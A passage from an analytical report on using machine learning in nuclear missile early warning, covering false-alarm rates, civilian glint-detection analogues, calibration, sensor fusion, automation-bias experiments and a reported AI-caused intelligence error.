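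In this field, the false-alarm rate is the share of all pixels that belong to false targets. One false target of 100 pixels counts the same as 100 false targets of one pixel each, although a warning crew would much prefer the first. At a rate of one pixel in a million, a sensor that scans 120 million pixels every ten seconds, as DSP does, would produce 120 false pixels per scan. Tracking would remove most random errors, but not a glint that persists and moves.

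Researchers also tend to train and test each network on the same data set, which Pang and colleagues warn may exaggerate its performance. When they tested networks across data sets, the networks generalised poorly. *Rethinking Representations for Cross-Domain Infrared Small Target Detection* (2026) reports a method that prevented more than half of the false alarms that two existing networks produced on unfamiliar data sets, while also improving detection. But halving the false alarms would make little difference to a warning system in which 99.9 percent of alarms are false.

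The targets in these tests are also larger than a distant missile, which may fill only one DSP square and so leave almost no shape for a network to use. *Na-IRSTD* limits its difficult test set to targets smaller than 20 pixels because existing sets contain many medium-sized ones, but the median target is still six pixels. Bouwmans and colleagues add that it makes little sense to look for a single best method, because different methods suit different environments. A good score on ships and drones is therefore weak evidence of how a network would handle sunlit cloud.

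### Meteors and sun glint on weather satellites

The closest civilian match to a missile-warning detector is NASA software that looks for bright meteors in data from the Geostationary Lightning Mapper, an instrument on American weather satellites. Like a warning satellite, the instrument watches a large part of the Earth for sudden light and sends down only the pixels that exceed a threshold. It takes 500 images a second at a wavelength of 0.777 micrometres. In *An Automated Bolide Detection Pipeline for GOES GLM*, Smith, Morris and colleagues (2021) sort the instrument's detections into lightning, meteors, and a third group of glints and instrument errors.

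A meteor brightens gradually, peaks late and fades quickly, usually within a fraction of a second, and follows a straight track on the map. Lightning flickers irregularly and its flashes are scattered. A glint tends to last much longer and may brighten and fade smoothly, but its position wanders, often because waves shift the brightest point on a body of water.

The first version of the software used six hand-written filters, much like the fixed tests in a conventional warning system. It typically made more than 50 detections a day on each satellite, and sometimes many more when there was a lot of glint. In a little over a year, the project published more than 1,700 meteors, or two to three a day from each satellite, so most of the detections were evidently false.

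Smith and colleagues attribute the false detections to the filters' rigid yes-or-no limits. They used detections labelled by hand to train a random forest, a model that combines the predictions of many decision trees. This reduced the false detections considerably, but people still had to check the remaining detections. Most candidates appeared over the oceans, where no ground camera could confirm them. The labels therefore depend heavily on human judgement, and a model trained on them may learn the checkers' mistakes.

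This case involves a similar orbit and similar reflections to missile warning, but meteors are much easier to tell from glints because they last less than a second. A missile can burn for about as long as a glint. A false meteor detection also wastes no more than a few minutes of someone's time.

In *Fireball streak detection with minimal CPU processing requirements*, Towner, Cupak and colleagues (2019) compared a small neural network with a conventional line-finding program on 24,457 images that one ground-based camera in Australia took over about a month. Their paper is an unfinished draft, so the figures are provisional.

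| | Line-finding program | Neural network |
|---|---|---|
| Large fireballs detected | 96% | 100% |
| Smaller fireballs detected | 67% | 82% |
| False detections per real event | About 4 | About 10 |
| False detections in a group of nights with a thunderstorm | 278 | 1,560 |

The difference for large fireballs comes from two tracks out of 51, so it could be due to chance. The difference in false detections is much larger. On the night of the thunderstorm, lightning lit up the edges of distant clouds, and the software mistook these bright lines for fireballs. The team had trained the network on equal numbers of positive and negative examples, starting with only about 200 of each, so the training data covered few kinds of harmless scene.

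### Satellite glints in sky surveys

Astronomers who look for exploding stars and other brief events have trouble with sunlight reflected from satellites and space debris. In *Impact of satellite glints on the transient science on ZTF scale*, Karpov and Peloton (2022) studied alerts from the Zwicky Transient Facility, a survey telescope in California that typically takes 30-second exposures. They removed repeat detections, known asteroids and likely errors around stars, which left 638,350 events that each appeared in only one image.

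A rotating satellite can flash several times as it crosses an image. A search without machine learning for such repeated flashes, with at least five along a smooth curve, found 73,368 glints, or 11.5 percent of the events.

The survey also uses a learned score for how likely a detection is to be real rather than an artefact of the camera or the processing. Up to 30 percent of events that scored above 0.8 were glints. Glints are real points of light, so their high scores weren't exactly wrong, but astronomers could still mistake them for distant explosions. A warning model trained to separate plumes from sensor noise could also give a cloud glint a high score, because the glint is real light and not noise.

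Checking tracks against the public satellite catalogue would not have removed all the glints, since 40 percent of the tracks matched no object in it. The geometric test also misses satellites that flash fewer than five times in an image.

*Tuning into spatial frequency space* (2024) trained classifiers to recognise satellites in alerts from the same survey. One model, given the full-resolution image around each alert, identified nearly all the satellites in the data set, whatever their brightness or the spacing of their flashes. This result covers only satellites, so it doesn't measure how often the model would reject a real astronomical event.

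Tanaka, Takahashi and colleagues (2025), in *Second-timescale Glints from Satellites and Space Debris Detected with Tomo-e Gozen*, used a Japanese camera that took two images a second. Their network processed three images at a time to find lights that appeared in only one. Its three classes were star, brief flash and background. Objects that left a streak fitted none of these, and the network classified some of them as flashes.

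Tanaka and colleagues removed the streaks with a conventional measurement of shape, which left 1,759 candidates. People then rejected 205, about 12 percent, as cosmic rays or errors near bright stars. The team thinks satellites and debris caused the remaining 1,554. It needed the objects' motion and a satellite catalogue to work out what the network had detected.

These surveys provide thousands of glints for training, far more than a military is likely to have over an enemy's missile fields. The glints also last less than a second and appear against a dark sky, so the detection rates don't apply to sunlit cloud. The problem of a missing class also applies to early warning, because a model can only choose among the categories its developers gave it.

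### Wildfires from orbit

Pearl and colleagues trained a network to find wildfires in simulated satellite images in two infrared bands. They used 1,000 images for training and another 1,000 for testing. Their preferred version found about 97 percent of the fires in the test images, and about 96 percent of its detections were correct.

Pearl and colleagues then simulated two satellites searching for fires over 14 days, using the locations of real fires. The network repeatedly mistook groups of small islands for fires, because the islands reflected much more sunlight than the dark sea around them. In the example they show, the network's confidence in the false fire was 73 percent. This was also its median confidence for detections in the test images, so a threshold high enough to exclude this false fire would also have discarded about half of those detections.

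The training images may explain this error. Pearl and colleagues placed the simulated satellite directly above land in every image, so the images probably included few small islands in open ocean. All the images also showed the Earth at the same moment on one August day, and none contained clouds.

To filter out false detections, the software combined the results of repeated passes and accepted a fire only when the combined confidence exceeded 95 percent. Bright ground also caused false detections in deserts at night, and in the example shown, this filter removed all but the brightest of them. The table gives overall results for satellites that could change their orbits to revisit likely fires. Some fires appear in it more than once because the software recorded them at slightly different positions.

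| Days since the start | Detections accepted so far | Real fires among them |
|---|---|---|
| 3.5 | 0 | None |
| 7 | 9 | 9 (100%) |
| 10.5 | 57 | 44 (77%) |
| 14 | 160 | 123 (77%) |

The filter used Bayes' rule and treated each pass as independent evidence, so repeating the same mistake raised its confidence. It assumed that the network would report a fire where there was none about 31 percent of the time. If the network mistakes an island for a fire with 73 percent confidence on every pass, the combined confidence rises to 86 percent on the second pass, 94 percent on the third and 97 percent on the fourth, and the software then accepts the island as a fire.

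If a network misclassifies a glint as a plume in one scan, it will probably do so again ten seconds later, because the sun and the cloud have hardly moved. Repeated scans can therefore produce false certainty, as in the fire simulation, though the simulation's percentages don't apply to missile warning.

### When the sensor, the missile or the light changes

Distribution shift is a difference between the data a model was trained on and the data it receives in use. It can happen slowly, as when a sensor ages and its noise increases. If a detector's threshold is fixed at six times the typical fluctuation and the fluctuation grows by 20 percent, the threshold is then only five times the fluctuation. For DSP, assuming bell-curve noise, this would increase random false detections from one every 85 seconds to about three a second.

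An adaptive threshold adjusts to the noise, but a learned model doesn't unless engineers design it to or retrain it. *Ivan-ISTD* (2025) trains networks with noise from real sensors because artificial noise imitates it poorly. It reports that this makes the networks more robust on other data sets, but engineers still need recordings of the noise the sensor will have later.

A new type of missile can suddenly change the data a detector receives. It might accelerate faster than older types or burn out sooner, and a model could give it a low score because it lacks a feature shared by every launch in the training data. Testing the model on known missile types excluded from its training only partly checks for this problem.

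An unfamiliar sun angle is more likely to cause a false alarm, as unfamiliar lighting probably did in 1983. The Soviet software apparently used written rules, so the problem isn't limited to learned models. But engineers can read a rule and work out what it will do when the sun is low, which is much harder with a network's millions of parameters.

Engineers can watch for slow changes by comparing a model's scores on ordinary background from month to month. This would probably reveal an ageing sensor, but it would not warn them of a rare alignment of sun and cloud, because the first sign of that might be a false alarm.

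### Confident mistakes and the extreme tail

A network can be most confident about a signal that is unlike anything in its training data. Its last step typically turns a raw score, z, into a probability:

p = 1 ÷ (1 + e^(−z))

Suppose a very simple model calculates z as brightness plus speed minus 10, in arbitrary units.

| Signal | Brightness | Speed | z | Probability of a launch |
|---|---|---|---|---|
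| Ordinary cloud | 3 | 1 | −6 | 0.2% |
| Typical launch | 8 | 6 | 4 | 98% |
| Glint brighter than anything in training | 20 | 2 | 12 | 99.9994% |

The model's confidence is higher for the glint than for the launch, because the glint is further from the boundary between the two classes. The formula does not measure whether the training data included such a bright signal. Real networks are far more complicated, but many end with the same or a similar formula.

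The wildfire network's confidence scores were too low on the test images and too high after repeat passes. On the test images, its confidence averaged 72 percent, although about 96 percent of its detections were correct. After the repeat passes, only 77 percent of the detections accepted at a combined confidence above 95 percent were real.

Engineers can often correct calibration with a test set, commonly by dividing every z by a single number chosen to make the probabilities match the results. This works well in the middle of the range, where there are plenty of examples, but small errors grow in the tail.

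Suppose the correction leaves every z 10 percent too high. When the model gives a launch a probability of 90 percent, the correct figure is about 88 percent, a difference few tests would detect. But limiting false alarms to one a century can require an error rate of about one in 36 million. At that level z is about 17.4, and if it is 10 percent too high, the true chance of a mistake is about one in 7.5 million, nearly five times as high.

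Finding such a rare false alarm directly would take tests on millions of harmless events, including the unusual glints most likely to cause it. A model's confidence score of 99.99999 percent is therefore mostly an extrapolation from much easier cases.

### Deliberate deception

Someone might try to make a launch look harmless or a harmless event look like a launch. Any detector faces this risk, but learned models add to it because they may rely on details of the data that their developers never noticed. Researchers have repeatedly shown that small, carefully chosen changes to an image can make a network misclassify it.

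Most such demonstrations change the pixels directly. Deceiving a warning satellite from outside is harder, because the light must come from a real source and pass through the atmosphere to a sensor whose design is secret. An adversary also can't easily check whether an attempt would work. But it controls part of the training data, since many of the recorded launches are its own.

A successful deception could matter more than an ordinary error because it needn't be rare. A glint over a missile field depends on the season and the weather, but an adversary could time a deception for a crisis. A military therefore can't use its peacetime false-alarm rate to set an upper limit on how often deliberate false alarms could occur. No public evidence shows how well a machine-learning warning detector would resist them. A second kind of sensor offers some protection, because the same deception would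 have to fool both sensors.

### Physics and longer sequences

Research on gas leaks offers the best evidence for combining machine learning with physics. According to *Towards Operational Automated Greenhouse Gas Plume Detection and Delineation*, false signals had kept fully automated plume detection out of operational use as of 2025. *Fully Automatic Trace Gas Plume Detection* (2026) describes a system meant to solve this problem. A learned model identifies possible plumes, then a physical model scores each one by how closely the measured light matches the gas's expected absorption pattern.

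In two years of data from EMIT, a NASA instrument on the International Space Station, this combination found 157 methane releases that earlier work had missed. It far outperformed machine learning alone. However, the count of 157 doesn't measure how often the system was wrong.

A missile detector could work the same way. A network would pick out possible tracks, and a second program would check each one with the conventional tests of acceleration, brightness and infrared bands. The network would mainly help by finding faint candidates, and the tests would still have their usual weaknesses.

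Sequences of images also help because they record movement and changes in brightness that a single image can't. The lightning mapper's glints differ from meteors mostly in how they change over time. In the sky survey, a single glint could look exactly like a star, and only the row of flashes showed that it came from a satellite.

### Several models or several sensors

An ensemble combines the results of several models, in the hope that they won't all make the same mistake. Pearl and colleagues tried an ensemble of two networks, one for each infrared band. If only one network detected a fire, the software halved the confidence of that detection. On the test images, the ensemble did slightly worse than the better network alone.

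The 14-day search had mixed results. The table compares the ensemble with a single network that received both bands merged into one image.

| | Single network | Ensemble |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed orbits: real fires among accepted detections | 35 of 46 | 19 of 20 |
| Changing orbits: real fires among accepted detections | 123 of 160 | 27 of 39 |

In both cases, the ensemble accepted far fewer false fires but also found far fewer real ones. With changing orbits, a larger share of its detections was false. Networks trained on the same scenes can also make the same errors, so even a unanimous result on an unfamiliar glint is weak evidence.

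Comparing views from separate cameras worked much better in the Australian fireball network. Its 50 cameras each produced 10 to 20 false detections a night, or 500 to 1,000 in total. Software matched detections between neighbouring cameras to calculate where each object was. A cloud edge that looked like a fireball in one camera's images usually had no match in another's. This left about 20 events a day for people to check, most of them still false.

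This method works on the same principle as viewing a glint in stereo from two satellites. It removed at least 96 percent of the false detections, and it didn't depend on how good the neural network was. Adding a second satellite may therefore help missile warning more than adding a second model.

### Unfamiliar signals and abstention

A program can also check whether a signal resembles the training data, for example by measuring how far its brightness, speed and other features lie from those of past examples. In the simple model above, this check would flag the glint with a brightness of 20, because no training example was close to that brightness, but it would not flag a glint whose features all fell within the usual range for launches.

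The shape test in the Japanese sky survey did something like this by hand, removing streaks that the network had no class for. It worked because the astronomers already knew that streaks would occur. Nobody seems to have published a measurement of how well such checks separate unfamiliar cloud glints from plumes. A new missile is also unfamiliar, so a warning system can't safely treat an unfamiliar signal as harmless.

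The alternative is for the model to abstain, leaving a signal unclassified and passing it to another check. This can make its remaining answers more reliable, because the hardest cases are left out. If the model receives 1,000 candidates a day and abstains on 1 percent, a crew has to examine ten a day, or about one every two and a half hours.

That workload could rise sharply in an attack. If an enemy launched 200 missiles of a type missing from the model's training data, the model might abstain on all of them within a few minutes. Peacetime tests would not predict this, because in peacetime unusual signals arrive one at a time.

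Waiting for more data also delays the warning. The wildfire software in effect abstained until repeated passes had raised its confidence above 95 percent, and it accepted nothing in the first three and a half days. A fire may still be burning by then, but a three-minute check of a possible missile could continue after the engines burn out and use up at least a quarter of the president's time to decide.

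A stricter confidence limit also reduces detection of faint signals more than bright ones. At the limit Tanaka and colleagues chose, their network detected about 90 percent of bright flashes but only half of those 2.5 times as bright as the camera's normal detection threshold. A missile detector would probably also abstain most often on faint signals, such as small missiles or missiles still low in the atmosphere, where early warning is most valuable.

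The least harmful way for a model to abstain is to send the signal on immediately, marked as unclassified, while other sensors look for the same event. This avoids holding back a warning of a real launch, but it gives the crew the hardest cases with no useful advice from the model and no extra time.

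## Where are states putting machine learning in missile warning, and can operators catch its mistakes?

When a model misclassifies a glint as a launch, the consequences depend on how the warning system uses the model and what else the crew can check. Machine learning could be used in four ways in such a system.

| Job | What the software does | What happens when it makes a mistake |
|---|---|---|
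| Filtering sensor data | Chooses which bright spots a crew gets to examine | A glint appears as a launch, or a real launch never appears |
| Combining sensors | Merges infrared, radar and other data into one assessment | One sensor's error can look like agreement between several |
| Advising officers | Explains an alarm or recommends a response | Officers receive a plausible but wrong argument |
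| Triggering action | Sends an order without waiting for a person | Nobody has a chance to stop it |

### Detecting a launch and predicting one

Some companies also use AI to predict launches before there is any engine light to detect, using signs such as vehicles leaving their base. Fortune (2024) reports that Rhombus Power, a contractor to American intelligence agencies, says it alerts government customers to imminent North Korean missile launches. The company won't name these customers, so outsiders can't check the claim.

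Rhombus also reportedly predicted Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine four months ahead, with 80 percent certainty. A single correct forecast can't show whether that percentage was well calibrated. North Korea tests missiles often enough for someone to score many predictions of those tests, but there are no nuclear attacks on which to test a system that predicts them.

A forecast can still affect how officers interpret a satellite alarm. Suppose they start with odds of 1 to 999 that an attack is under way, and a model issues a forecast that is ten times more likely before a real attack than at other times. The odds rise to 10 to 999, a probability of about 1 percent. If the detection software has already included the forecast in its score and the officers count it again, the odds become 100 to 999, a probability of about 9 percent, without any new evidence. Under the two-out-of-three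 rule that Blair attributed to NORAD, a mistaken forecast and a glint could be enough for a high-confidence assessment.

### The United States and Russia

In January 2026, US Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth announced a plan to give AI tools to about three million military and civilian personnel, at every classification level. The plan included projects for battle management, intelligence and decision-making. It could extend to missile warning centers, but it doesn't show that any of them uses machine learning to detect launches.

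Another clue from 2026 is also inconclusive. According to CBS News' *How the military is using AI in war*, an internal Pentagon memo hinted that the military was using technology from the AI company Anthropic in areas including nuclear weapons and ballistic missile defense. The Pentagon had called for the technology's removal within six months. The memo doesn't reveal what the software did, and even a program that drafts maintenance reports for a missile base would count as AI in nuclear weapons.

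The word "automation" is just as broad. *A Stable Nuclear Future?* (2019) lists early warning among the nuclear operations where automation has a niche role, but "automation" there could mean the fixed rules that have filtered satellite data since the 1970s.

More is known about how the US military uses AI to choose targets. *What is Human in Judgment?* (Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin, 2026) describes the Maven Smart System, which finds targets using image recognition and other data. Before 2026, one Army corps used it with 20 people to match the performance of a targeting cell from the 2003 Iraq war that had more than 2,000. US Central Command reportedly used it heavily in the 2026 war against Iran. Finding a vehicle in an image is more like detecting a launch than writing a report is, but targeting crews can often take another picture before they act, while a warning crew may have only the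 few minutes that a missile's engine burns.

Kahn and colleagues also write that the United States, China and Russia are all experimenting with AI that supports decisions in their command structures, to prepare for conventional war. That is weak evidence about whether Russia uses AI in missile warning. The Russian defence ministry's count of detected launches doesn't help either, because it doesn't show how software or crews identified them.

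The Soviet Union came closest to automatic triggering with its preliminary command, which could let a reserve post order a launch by itself. That arrangement relied on fixed conditions, not machine learning.

### Chinese research on combining sensors

China's published research is more specific. The US Defense Department assessed in December 2025 that China uses large radars and infrared satellites to detect incoming missiles so that it can strike back before the missiles explode. *Experts Indicate Evolving Safeguards for Early Warning Counterstrike Posture* (Richter and Tom, 2026), a study for the Jamestown Foundation, an American research organisation, examines how Chinese writers propose to avoid false alarms under such a policy.

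Most of the proposed remedies are technical. In 2019 and 2020, researchers linked to the Chinese air force's early-warning academy published studies of what causes false alarms in infrared satellites and how to suppress them. A 2021 method combines several scans around a target's predicted position, much like the conventional tracking tests. Other researchers want to combine measurements from many sensors, which is called sensor fusion. Papers from 2017 and 2018, by researchers affiliated with the People's Liberation Army (PLA), use neural networks to produce a single identification of a ballistic missile. A later study from a missile test complex in Xinjiang aimed to make such identification faster and more automatic.

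Richter and Tom think China probably lacks a firm requirement for dual phenomenology, given this interest in fusion and the military's emphasis on speed. They point to a 2020 military textbook that stresses rapid response and hardly mentions false alarms. They also cite a 2018 analysis of 904 Chinese technical writings on AI. The Chinese writers worried mainly about missed detections, unlike American military analysts. A Chinese official in charge of missile equipment research was reportedly praised for removing security measures that slowed command and control.

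Chinese writers have also warned about false alarms. In 2021 an expert in the military's newspaper cited the false alarms of 1980 and 1983 to argue against automated nuclear retaliation. Richter and Tom think China is unlikely to keep a system for automated retaliation under its present policy. In 2024 the retired colonel Zhou Bo argued that raising the readiness of nuclear forces would make false alarms more likely.

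The evidence that China values fusion is stronger than the evidence that it lacks a rule requiring separate confirmation. Such a rule would probably be secret, and engineers writing about neural networks would have little reason to mention it. Shooting down missiles also requires identifying them, so the fusion papers may not concern nuclear retaliation. Richter and Tom think Chinese work on detecting cruise missiles and stealth aircraft is mainly for air and missile defense, and they acknowledge that outsiders cannot assess China's requirements with high confidence.

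### How a merged result can hide disagreement

Fusing data from different sensors partly cancels out their random errors, can keep the system working if one sensor fails, and may reveal a target too faint for either sensor alone. But Richter and Tom warn that operators under time pressure may rely on a high-confidence merged result and stop checking whether two separate systems agree.

A simple form of fusion multiplies the sensors' likelihood ratios. A ratio above 1 is evidence of an attack. The table compares an attack that both sensors detect with a glint that an infrared model badly misclassifies.

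| | Infrared ratio | Radar ratio | Merged ratio | Do both sensors support an attack? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Real attack | 100 | 100 | 10,000 | Yes |
| Misjudged glint | 100,000 | 0.1 | 10,000 | No |

If the odds of an attack were 1 to 1,000 beforehand, the merged result is a 91 percent chance of attack in both cases. In the glint case, though, the radar evidence counts against an attack, but one extreme infrared score outweighs it. A learned model's confidence is least trustworthy when its scores are extreme. An officer who receives only the 91 percent figure can't tell the two cases apart.

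The infrared error can also lead to a false radar match. Suppose software uses the false infrared track to predict where a missile should appear, then searches 1,000 small cells of radar data there. At the radar's normal threshold, noise produces a false echo in one cell in a million, so the chance of at least one false match is about 0.1 percent. If the software lowers the threshold because of the infrared track, and noise then produces a false echo in one cell in 1,000, that chance rises to 63 percent. The display could then list the object as detected by both infrared and radar, even though the radar match depended on the infrared track. Further checks of the radar track might remove the match.

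A conventional program could make either mistake. A learned model might also ignore one sensor without anyone noticing. If nearly all the launches in its training data had clear infrared signals but patchy radar coverage, training could give the radar data almost no influence. The model's warnings would then be attributed to both sensors but depend almost entirely on infrared. Even if only 1 percent of alarms have a shared cause like this, most of the benefit of a second sensor disappears.

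Fusion can be compatible with dual phenomenology. A system can keep separate infrared and radar assessments beside the merged one, and officers can use the merged result only as advice. Richter and Tom list both practices as signs that a country still requires independent confirmation, but they find few such signs in Chinese writings.

The radar assessment isn't independent if the same model produces all three assessments, or if the infrared alarm changes the radar's threshold. The radar crew would need its own software, a threshold that doesn't depend on the satellite, and a way to report "not in view yet" instead of "no missile." The drawback is that a country following this rule would have to wait for the radar even when the merged result already looked certain.

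### An adviser that argues the alarm is false

AI could also give officers reasons to doubt an alarm. Sankaran (2019), in *A Different Use for Artificial Intelligence in Nuclear Weapons Command and Control*, distinguishes two pressures on the people who handle a nuclear alarm. They have too much information and too little time, a problem that decades of automation have already reduced, and they fear causing mass killing or failing to stop it. He quotes the physicist Richard Garwin, who wrote that the warning system reduces the decision-maker's part to endorsing what the sensors and communications report.

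Sankaran therefore proposes an algorithm that searches sensor data and other information for evidence that no attack is happening. In his view, people have prevented disasters by offering another explanation for what their equipment showed. His examples include Petrov and the American general Leonard Perroots, who advised against raising readiness during a NATO exercise in 1983 even though parts of the Soviet forces were on unusual alert. Sankaran suggests training the algorithm on past false alerts and warning failures.

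That training set would be tiny. The seven well-known false warnings described earlier had four different kinds of cause. A program that rejected every alarm would have been right all seven times, but its output would not help operators judge whether an alarm was real, because it would reject a real attack too.

Suppose instead that the adviser labels 95 percent of false alarms and 5 percent of real attacks as false. An alarm that had an even chance of being real would then have only a 5 percent chance if the adviser labeled it false. That would be valuable, but the adviser would also mislabel one real attack in 20. Engineers could estimate that error rate only from simulated attacks, which may lack whatever makes a real one confusing.

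An enemy could also design an attack to resemble what an advisory model would classify as a false alarm. Petrov distrusted a warning of only five missiles, and a model that learned from his case to distrust such warnings might dismiss a real small strike meant to blind radars or kill leaders. The harm would be greatest for a country that relied on launching its own missiles before the enemy's warheads arrived.

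The proposal is more persuasive if the adviser looks for facts that officers can check. It might show that the bright spot is almost exactly where sunlight would reflect toward the satellite, that a second satellite viewing the same place recorded nothing, or that the data came from a training computer. Officers could use such evidence without trusting the adviser's overall conclusion. They should also be able to get evidence that the alarm is real just as quickly, because a program built only to find doubts will leave out evidence of a real attack.

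### How often people accept a wrong answer

All these arrangements depend on people disagreeing with software when it is wrong. Automation bias is the tendency to rely on a machine more than its accuracy justifies. It can lead people to accept a wrong answer, or to fail to act because the machine gave no alert. Algorithm aversion is the opposite tendency, to reject good advice because it comes from a machine.

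Kahn and colleagues tested 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's academy, in May 2025. The cadets judged whether a pictured aircraft belonged to their own military or an enemy's, using the taper of the wing and the shapes of the wing tip and tail. After five practice rounds with feedback, they had ten test rounds, with seven or ten seconds to answer. In most rounds they then received a suggestion and could change their answer. The researchers randomly varied whether the suggestion came from an AI or a human analyst, whether it was right, and whether its source was described as extensively tested or still in testing.

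The comparison group was 702 civilians aged 25 or younger with some university education, from nine countries, who had done the same task in 2022. In the easier rounds with AI advice, including those in which the advice was right, cadets switched to a wrong answer 3.9 percent of the time and civilians 9.0 percent. Counting only the rounds with wrong advice, Kahn and colleagues estimate with a statistical model that the rates were about 8 percent for cadets and 18 percent for civilians.

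The difference between cadets and civilians may not come from military training. Cadets got 77 percent of the practice rounds right, while civilians got 52 percent, barely better than guessing, so the civilians had good reason to take advice. Kahn and colleagues still found a difference after adjusting for practice scores. But the cadets had volunteered, earned a small course bonus and took the test three years after the civilians, when AI was more familiar.

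Kahn and colleagues also report that both groups rejected correct AI advice in about 45 percent of trials. This figure is probably inflated, because it seems to count people as rejecting the advice when they kept a first answer that the AI had agreed with. With 702 civilians, five easier rounds each and AI advice in four of the nine experimental conditions, about 1,560 trials should have included AI advice. The study counts 1,592, so it doesn't seem to have excluded trials in which the AI agreed with the person's first answer.

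Cadets also changed their answers nearly twice as often when the source was described as extensively tested. The experiment assigned right and wrong suggestions at random, so this description was no guide to whether a suggestion was correct, although Kahn and colleagues interpret the result as well-placed trust. A warning crew could likewise give too much weight to a model's good test record when faced with a kind of glint that the tests left out.

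*Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (Horowitz and Kahn, 2023), the earlier and larger study, used the same task with 9,000 adults. Among people who received AI advice, the predicted chance of changing an answer was 20 percent for those with the least knowledge and experience of AI, 25 percent for those with a moderate amount, and 16 percent for those with the most. These figures include changes to both right and wrong answers, so they measure how much people relied on the AI, not how often it misled them. They suggest that a short introduction to AI could make an operator more willing to follow it. People also changed their answers more often in the harder rounds, and the cases a model passes to a crew are likely to be hard ones.

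Other experiments give mixed results. *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025) found nine studies with evidence of automation bias and four without. In all four studies without it, the participants were experts doing tasks that matched their work. Several of the other studies used paid online workers, who had no stake in the outcome and had a reason to finish quickly. Trained warning crews might therefore do better than the average participant in these studies.

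But expertise didn't prevent two accidents in the 2003 Iraq war, in which American Patriot air-defense missile crews shot down friendly aircraft. *A Stable Nuclear Future?* recounts that the operators made the final decision on whether to fire but believed incorrect signals from their automated radar. Army investigators described a culture of "trusting the system without question." Horowitz and Kahn count three deaths and add that normal practice favoured the automatic settings.

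Operators can also wrongly distrust software. According to Kahn and colleagues, the combat system on the American warship Vincennes correctly identified Iran Air Flight 655 as a civilian airliner in 1988, but the crew, under extreme stress, rejected the identification and shot the plane down. Telling operators to be more sceptical of software would not have helped in that case.

None of these experiments tested missile-warning crews, whose work differs from the aircraft task in ways that probably make automation bias worse. The participants gave their own answer before receiving advice, whereas a crew may hear the alarm before looking at the data. The AI in the experiment was also wrong about half the time. A deployed model would be right almost every time, and Kahn and colleagues cite a 2016 review that found more automation bias when a system was consistently accurate than when its accuracy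 varied. The aircraft task also didn't test whether people notice a target the software fails to report, which crews would have to do if a filter wrongly screened out a launch.

### The false report about a Chinese ship

Lillis and Cohen (2026), in *US military had close call after using AI for false intelligence report*, reported for CNN that an intelligence report containing an AI error circulated across the US military that spring, during the war with Iran. The intelligence report falsely claimed that a Chinese ship in the Middle East was carrying parts for a nuclear weapons program, and the military began planning a response.

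Ynetnews' *AI error nearly led US to seize Chinese ship*, which summarises CNN's account, reports that an analyst at Special Operations Command entered information about the ship's cargo list into a chatbot. The chatbot combined secret signals intelligence with public sources and misidentified the cargo. The analyst then used AI again to format the findings as a standard intelligence report. Armed personnel were preparing to board the ship, and aircraft were in the air, when officials examined the report more closely and discovered how the analyst had produced it.

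The account comes from four unnamed people, and the Pentagon did not respond to CNN. CNN could not determine what the ship was carrying or whether the chatbot was a commercial product. One source said the report "almost started a war," but a boarding would not necessarily have led to one.

Chatbots and infrared classifiers are very different software, so this case doesn't indicate how often a missile detector would fail, but the way the mistake spread is more relevant. The chatbot merged several kinds of evidence, and the standard format made its conclusion look like ordinary intelligence work. Officers who received the report apparently couldn't tell from it that a chatbot had made the central judgement. Operators would have the same problem with a merged missile alarm that didn't identify what each sensor contributed.

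Officials caught the error because someone checked the source of the claim, and they had time to do so before the boarding. The Indian Express' *How an AI chatbot’s false nuclear warning almost triggered US-China war* also reports, citing CNN's sources, that the military and intelligence agencies have no single set of guidelines for using AI and that analysts feel pressure to produce reports faster. Defense One (2026) describes research at the Wharton business school in which people followed a chatbot's answers even when they knew the answers were wrong. If that also happens in warning centers, labelling a result as AI-generated won't be enough protection.

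### What an operator needs in order to disagree

To reject a false alarm on good grounds, an operator needs something to compare it with. In the harder rounds of the aircraft experiment, one of the identifying features was completely hidden, so nobody could check the suggestion against the picture. Kahn and colleagues therefore left those rounds out of their count of automation bias. A crew is in a similar position if it receives only "launch, 97 percent" and can't look at the satellite's picture, as Petrov's crew could.

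A satellite with enough memory could send a small patch of its image with every alarm, because the amount of data needed is modest. A patch of 100 by 100 detector squares contains 10,000 brightness values. At ten bits each, one scan takes 100,000 bits and ten scans take a million, which would fill the DSP satellite's entire radio link for about one second. The patches would not help when the onboard software wrongly discards a launch, because no alarm would prompt the satellite to send one. Engineers would have to save a sample of rejected signals and check them later, which could improve the filter but would be too late to warn of the missed launch.

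Operators also need to be able to correct mistakes easily. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes a randomised experiment in which 2,784 people reviewed suggestions labelled as coming from an AI. They were less likely to correct wrong suggestions when doing so took extra effort. If a warning crew can confirm an alarm with one button but has to fill in a form to reject it, the display biases the crew towards confirming.

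The crew also needs evidence that the model hasn't influenced. An infrared analyst and a radar analyst could each record a judgement before either sees the merged result, much as people in the aircraft experiment committed to an answer first. This would use some of the available time.

The time available limits every other safeguard. If a machine-learning model detected launches 30 seconds sooner, commanders could use those seconds to check the alarm or to send it up the chain of command faster, but only checking would make a false alarm easier to catch.

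Authority matters too, though the Patriot crews show that it isn't enough. An officer who expects punishment for rejecting a real attack, but not for passing on a false one, has a strong reason to accept the machine's result. *International AI Safety Report 2026* notes that accountability affects how strong automation bias is and how long it lasts. A rule could let crews mark an alarm as disputed without stopping it, so commanders would receive both the model's result and the crew's objection.

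Crews would get little practice at catching a model's mistakes in real operations. If a model gave one false launch report a century, an operator who served for three years would have about a 3 percent chance of seeing one. Exercises would therefore have to include planted mistakes, both false alarms and missed launches. They would also have to be kept strictly separate from the live system, because exercise data caused the American false alarm of November 1979.

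### What promises of human control cover

In November 2024 Presidents Xi Jinping and Joe Biden affirmed that a human should remain "in the loop" in nuclear decision-making, as Richter and Tom note. This rules out letting software decide by itself to use nuclear weapons, but it doesn't restrict how software filters sensor data, combines it or advises the person who decides. A leader could therefore keep the promise and still order a launch because software had combined sensor data into a false alarm.

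The Biden administration's 2022 Nuclear Posture Review promised to keep a human in the loop for all actions "critical to informing and executing" a president's decision to start or end the use of nuclear weapons. Missile warning plainly informs such a decision, but the wording doesn't specify what the human has to do. The promise can't mean that a person must approve every filtering step, because people could not examine every square that a satellite scans. It might mean only that an officer reads the final assessment. A later administration can also change the policy.

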